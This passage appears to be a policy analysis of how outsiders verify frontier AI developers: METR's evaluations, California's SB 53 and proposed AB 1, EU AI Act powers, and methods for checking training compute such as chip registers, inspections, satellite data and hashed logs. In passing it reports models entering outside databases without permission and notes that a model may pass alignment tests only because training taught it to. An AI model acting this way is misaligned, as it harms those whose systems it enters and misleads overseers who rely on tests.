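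METR has one advantage over American bank examiners, which is that it can publish its findings, while theirs are confidential. The public therefore has to rely on examiners' power to make a bank change. METR has no such power over companies and has to rely on embarrassing them. Examiners' power doesn't guarantee success either. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

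Gyges also argues that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The November publications are some evidence against favouritism, because METR wrote that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold by July and pointed out the redactions. But friendship is most likely to affect close judgements, such as METR's agreement that the risk was low, and readers can't fully check those.

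Gyges's complaint about staffing is also fair, though it should be easier to fix. The November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks to answer one main question about one company. At that rate, checking all four claims in the first table continuously at the five leading developers would take about 50 people (2.5 × 4 × 5). That is a small number for this industry, but few people have the expertise, and the developers want to hire them too.

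Adding evaluators also gives thieves more targets. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a part METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got no sensitive information, but called both near misses. Having evaluators work on the developer's laptops, as they do at Anthropic, should reduce this danger.

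### SB 53 after a year

California's attorney general enforces SB 53, but first has to learn of a violation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025) that the law had no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

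A year later, researchers convened by the Carnegie Endowment found much the same weakness, though they are more sympathetic to the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and on government bodies to verify what the companies say. The idea comes from Bommasani and colleagues. Legislators didn't know enough to prescribe safeguards, so they tried to make companies produce the evidence for better rules later.

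Disclosure has developed faster than verification. In the law's first year, models were documented exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission, risks that had been hypothetical before. But Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California still needs more capable evaluators, a way to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Some basic choices also remain open, including how detailed a company's framework has to be and how officials should sort incident reports.

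The careers of people who worked on the Carnegie report show how few experts there are. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must publish one of whistleblower reports, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. The data in both will be anonymised and aggregated, so they may show whether companies are using the system, but not which companies aren't.

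### European powers and California's AB 1

Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand any information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying, without waiting for a tip. If that isn't enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. Under Article 93 it can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and they also apply to a developer that gives misleading answers or refuses access. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $1.95 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single fine under SB 53.

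These powers look strong on paper, but the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules only since August 2026 and hasn't yet faced a serious dispute with a leading developer.

California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53 to give the state some comparable powers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on December 7, 2026, the same day as SB 27. Mowshowitz reports that the attorney general is a co-sponsor.

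| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | AB 1, as introduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Outsiders inside the company | None required | Commission or its experts can test a model | Evaluators assigned by the state |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | "Without undue delay" | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
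| Orders to the company | None without a court | Commission can require changes or withdrawal | Emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information |

AB 1 would broaden the definition of a critical safety incident to include cases like those of summer 2026, strengthen whistleblower protections, and require developers to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally. The state would assign the evaluators, so a developer couldn't pick a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. This would be much closer to bank supervision than METR's arrangement is.

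The bill would also cover more companies. Its heaviest duties, including the embedded evaluators, would apply to any frontier developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research, a tenth of the figure in SB 27. Finding qualified evaluators for every company of that size could be the hardest part. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects its drafters to fix some technical problems first.

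### Auditing without agreed standards

Financial auditors apply established accounting rules, but no equivalent exists for the risk of losing control of an AI model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is therefore too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make standardised claims that someone could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to pass. Cotra concludes that companies should publish their evidence so that many researchers can argue over it and standards can develop.

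Her argument applies mainly to judgements about risk. An evaluator doesn't need a mature science to check whether Anthropic waited 14 days or how soon OpenAI reported a break-in. Until the science improves, evaluators will be more reliable on such questions than on whether a model is safe.

Cotra's proposal also conflicts with trade secrecy, as the redactions at Anthropic show. Belfield suggests a compromise in which companies publish a summary and give the details to a trusted body such as their home government. For example, a company could state publicly that its security meets its commitments, and tell the government which measures it uses. Sharing commercial details with a government also shouldn't raise the competition-law problems that sharing them with rivals can. But only a few officials would see the evidence, instead of the many researchers Cotra wants, so the compromise would help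 enforcement more than science.

Comparing companies is even harder because each writes its own policy. Suppose one company promises to review every session in which an AI agent changes the company's training code, and reviews 95 percent of them. Another promises "appropriate monitoring" and reviews 20 percent. An auditor who holds each company to its own policy must fail the first and could pass the second, so companies would learn to promise less.

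Auditors could avoid this by also reporting the same facts about every developer, even where their policies use different terms: the share of agent sessions the developer reviews, the number of days between the end of a model's training and its first use in research, and the number of hours between noticing an incident and reporting it. None of these figures would reveal how to build a better model, so trade secrecy would be a poor reason to withhold them.

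## Checking how much compute is being used

Compute is easier for outsiders to observe than a company's conduct, because a large training run needs thousands of scarce chips, a building to house them and as much electricity as a small town. Other companies make the chips, sell or rent them out, and supply the power, so they have records the developer doesn't control.

### How many chips a large run needs

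Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, and achieves 40 percent of that on average. In 90 days it performs:

10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore need about 32,000 such chips for 90 days, and a run of 10^25 FLOP about 3,200. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) prices 16 H100s at about $500,000. The table uses both figures.

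| Training compute (FLOP) | Chips for a 90-day run | Power | Cost of the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 320 megawatts | $10 billion |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 megawatts | $1 billion |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 3.2 megawatts | $100 million |
| 10^24 | 320 | 320 kilowatts | $10 million |
| 10^23 | 32 | 32 kilowatts | $1 million |
| 10^22 | 3 | 3 kilowatts | $100,000 |

A billion-dollar chip purchase is hard to hide from the seller, but a few chips are easier to hide, since three fit in one server and use about as much power as an electric kettle. A slower training run also needs fewer chips, and 10,000 could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. A treaty can therefore limit a site's speed, in FLOP per second, as well as the total compute used for one model. Speed is easier to check because an inspector can work it out by counting chips.

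New chips are easy to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Older chips are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If those were as fast as H100s, they could do about 30 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, though they probably belong to many owners.

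Checking compliance with a limit on compute involves keeping known chips from being used to break the rules, making sure new chips go to known sites, and finding undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding undeclared chips is the first of these tasks to become infeasible as the threshold falls.

### How ready the methods are

Two reviews from 2026 rate the available methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. Both sets of ratings are the researchers' own judgements, not trial results.

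| Method | What it can prove | What it reveals | Does it exist? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declarations | What the company claims | Whatever the rule asks for | Yes |
| Cloud providers' records | How many chip-hours a customer used | Size and timing of the work | Records exist, but audits of them would be new |
| Chip registers and location checks | Who has a chip and roughly where it is | The owner's stock of chips | Near-term |
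| Inspections | That declared chips are present | Layout and equipment of the site | Yes |
| Satellite and power data | That a large site exists and how much power it uses | Very little | Yes, for large sites |
| Hashed logs | That records shown later match the original traffic | Almost nothing until a check | Design only |
| Partial re-running | That a declared run produced a declared model | Code, data and weights, but only to a trusted data centre | Needs research |
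| Meters and licences in chips | How much a chip computed, or that it had permission | Depends on the design | Needs research |

### Records, registers and inspections

In a declaration, a developer or data-centre owner reports its chips and training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance* says that the EU, the Biden order and Britain's voluntary scheme all relied on self-reported figures from companies, with no independent technical check. A declaration is still useful, because an inspector can compare it with other evidence and a regulator can punish a false one.

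Cloud providers' records are the easiest to use for comparison because providers already log chip use for billing. Avellar and Grunewald describe a procedure in which the provider calculates each customer's total compute from the chips used, as a developer would, and compares it with the hours billed. The provider reports to an auditor or the government twice a year, without handing over the customer's code, data or weights.

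OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so such records could cover most of their training. A company that runs its own data centres, as Google does, would be reporting on itself. Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as only moderately effective, partly because a provider doesn't know what a customer is doing elsewhere. They suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

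A chip register records each chip's serial number, owner and location. A location check can test whether the recorded location is right. A server at a known place sends a message that only one chip can answer, and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. For comparison, $12.5 million would buy only about 400 H100s. But a location check works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network, and it doesn't show how the chip is used.

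The United States may soon require something like this. The Chip Security Act would make exporters verify where advanced chips are, through inspections, company statements or timed signals. A House committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and in November senators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Avellar and Grunewald report that the company is building location checks for its Blackwell chips, which supports Foster's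 account.

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as well established and highly effective, but inspections are also expensive and intrusive, and they can fail. In 2026, US prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China and staging an inspection. Inspectors therefore need to confirm that equipment is present and works.

A cheaper option is to ask the owner to send a few randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within a day or two. If a tenth of a site's chips were missing, a request for 30 would include at least one missing chip about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). This would add little work for the owner, because data centres already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. Nobody yet uses this method to enforce export controls, but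 Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective.

### Satellite images and power data

A government can use satellites to look for data centres without the other side's permission, and the images reveal almost no trade secrets. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images, but missed all four smaller ones. The main clue is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs a large cooling plant that looks odd on such a small building, while one with 1,000 can use the kind found on hotels and supermarkets. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study, and intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller sites.

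By this standard, satellites should find a site capable of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, but could miss one capable of only 10^25. The American state thresholds are therefore much easier to check from outside than the European one, although all of them are easy to check if the developer opens its records.

Electricity data has a similar limit, because data centres, cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and chemical plants all have high, steady demand. The data is more useful at a site that inspectors already know about, because it shows roughly how hard the chips are working, though not whether they are training a language model or simulating the weather.

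### Proving what the chips did

After counting the chips, an inspector still has to find out what they computed, and trade secrets matter most at this step. One approach relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Changing the data changes the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the data. A company can hand over hashes of its records without showing the records, and an inspector can later ask for a few originals and check that they match the hashes.

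*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would fingerprint all the data entering or leaving a data centre. The inspector receives only hashes, and the company can watch that connection to make sure nothing else gets out. The original data goes to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the inspector. The chance that random checks catch a false record depends on the number of checks and the share of records that are false, not on the amount of traffic. If 0.1 percent of records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.01 percent are false, the chance falls to 27 percent.

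Nobody has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device is meant to stop the results of a forbidden training run from leaving the site unnoticed, though it would not detect the run directly. It would work only if inspectors also made sure that the site had no other connections.

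Partial re-running goes further by testing whether a declared training run really happened:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used in between.
2. It gives the inspector hashes of these records, so it can't alter them later.
3. The inspector chooses some stretches of training at random.
4. A data centre that both sides trust repeats those stretches from the saved weights and compares the results.
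5. The inspector learns only whether they match.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that the trusted data centre could be used in the same way to check other claims, such as the developer's reported test results. But the data centre would hold some of the developer's most valuable secrets, so it would need very strict security and perhaps new hardware. Repeating a computation exactly is also difficult, because small differences in the order of operations can change the result. *Hardware-Level Governance* therefore classes re-running as needing research.

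Re-running can confirm only the work a company has declared. To find undeclared work, the inspector has to compare the declared total with what the chips could have done, which leaves a wide margin of error. Suppose 32,000 chips ran for 90 days and the company declared 10^26 FLOP, which implies 40 percent utilisation. If utilisation was actually 50 percent, the company left out another 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model well above the European threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists better estimates of utilisation among the unsolved research problems.

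A meter inside each chip would reduce this uncertainty. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them. One proposal would add thousands of small security circuits to each chip, taking up less than 1 percent of its area. Each would stop working unless an authority kept renewing its licence. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become common enough to matter. They would arrive far too late for a waiting period or compute cap that starts in 2027.

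### What proposed treaties would have to check

Some proposed treaties have thresholds far below those in current law. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. One is an agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted for a coalition led by the United States and China. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), proposes another, the "pause button". The other two are *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre. The table converts their limits on computing speed into numbers of chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second.

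| Proposal | Monitoring or licence above | Ban above | Limits on a site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | 10^25 FLOP | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 100 chips, ban above 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 1,000 chips, ban above 100,000 |

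*International Agreements on AI Safety* found some earlier proposals with thresholds as low as 10^21 FLOP. The main argument for a low threshold is that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. Scher and colleagues think setting the threshold too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

A lower threshold means that far more places need checking. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, enough to power 100. Millions of ordinary businesses also each use at least as much power as a site that small. Scher and colleagues' proposal would require monitoring even smaller sites.

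The 16-chip limit fits their ban well at first, since 16 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they could reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so an unmonitored site could easily do a run that requires approval. For those runs, the agreement would depend heavily on owners asking permission, backed by informants and intelligence.

A higher threshold is easier to check but allows larger training runs. A ban above 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped even Grok 4, the largest known run. Verification isn't certain even at that level, because Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A site with 100,000 could perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and would need about 290 days to reach 10^27. Inspectors would therefore have more time to find a site before it broke a 10^27 limit than before it broke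 a 10^26 limit.

### What weakens the checks

Developers have traditionally trained large models in one place, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. New methods need much less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up as frontier models advance, but they weaken any rule based only on the size of each site.

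Training across many sites is less efficient, so it needs more chips in total. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) therefore recommends registers and location checks, which would count the chips wherever they are. These would work less well if developers learned to combine new chips with unregistered old ones. Barnett suggests limiting the memory an unmonitored site can have, or lowering the limit on its chips. A lower chip limit would bring more universities and small companies under inspection. Barnett also considers asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic patterns, but a competent adversary might defeat this, and it would mean monitoring the traffic of people who have nothing to do with AI.

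Better algorithms make every check harder by reducing the number of chips a dangerous run needs. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a run that takes 32,000 chips today would take fewer than 10,000 in about 13 months, too few for satellites to find reliably. At tenfold a year, this would take six months. Scher and colleagues, like Barnett, would restrict the research itself. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check compliance through interviews and informants. This would have serious drawbacks, because governments would be deciding which questions scientists may study, and they would be monitoring people as well as chips.

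Training is also hard to tell from inference. In one set of experiments, software that analyzed power use, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. But the users in those experiments were cooperative, and no one has systematically tested how well the software works when users try to disguise what they are doing. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction harder, because the model spends much of its training producing answers, as it does for customers.

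This problem would also affect the research cap in California's SB 27. A cloud provider's bill can show that Anthropic used a million chip-hours, but not how many of them were used to serve customers. An inspector would need internal logs or an embedded evaluator to find that out.

### One government or two rivals

A government checking its own companies has legal powers that make crude methods more effective. It can demand a cloud provider's records, enter a building, question employees under oath and fine a company that lies. It can also compare a developer's declaration with its chip purchases and electricity bills, and a company would struggle to falsify all of these without help from its suppliers. *Hardware-Level Governance* concludes that domestic rules can work with methods that are mostly available now, such as cloud records and customer identity checks. A treaty would depend much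 more on chip meters and re-running, which still need years of research.

In an agreement between rival countries, the government that enforces the rules at home may be the one breaking them. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Each would also worry that the other's inspectors were spies, and that the other had tampered with the monitoring equipment it supplied. For this reason, Cankaya and colleagues designed their device so that neither side has to trust the other's processors.

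Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering. Someone who cheats would have to defeat all of them. The last three could start soonest because they need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that punishes informants. Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to be possible to evade until research makes substantial progress.

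Inspectors who check only declared sites can miss secret ones. Avellar and Grunewald recount that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities in the 1980s but missed its secret weapons programme. The agency now considers everything it knows about a country's nuclear abilities. Inspecting AI compute would be harder in one respect, because chips don't give off radiation that a detector could pick up at a border.

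Military sites may be the hardest to check. Barnett points out that states may refuse to let foreign inspectors into these sites even when there are no forbidden chips inside. A government could then keep its promise without being able to prove it.

If rivals can't agree on a way to monitor running chips, they could switch them off and let inspectors confirm that the chips stay off. The inspectors would need no access to code or weights, and the method would work with today's chips. But the owners would lose all the income from those chips, including income from uses that nobody considers dangerous.
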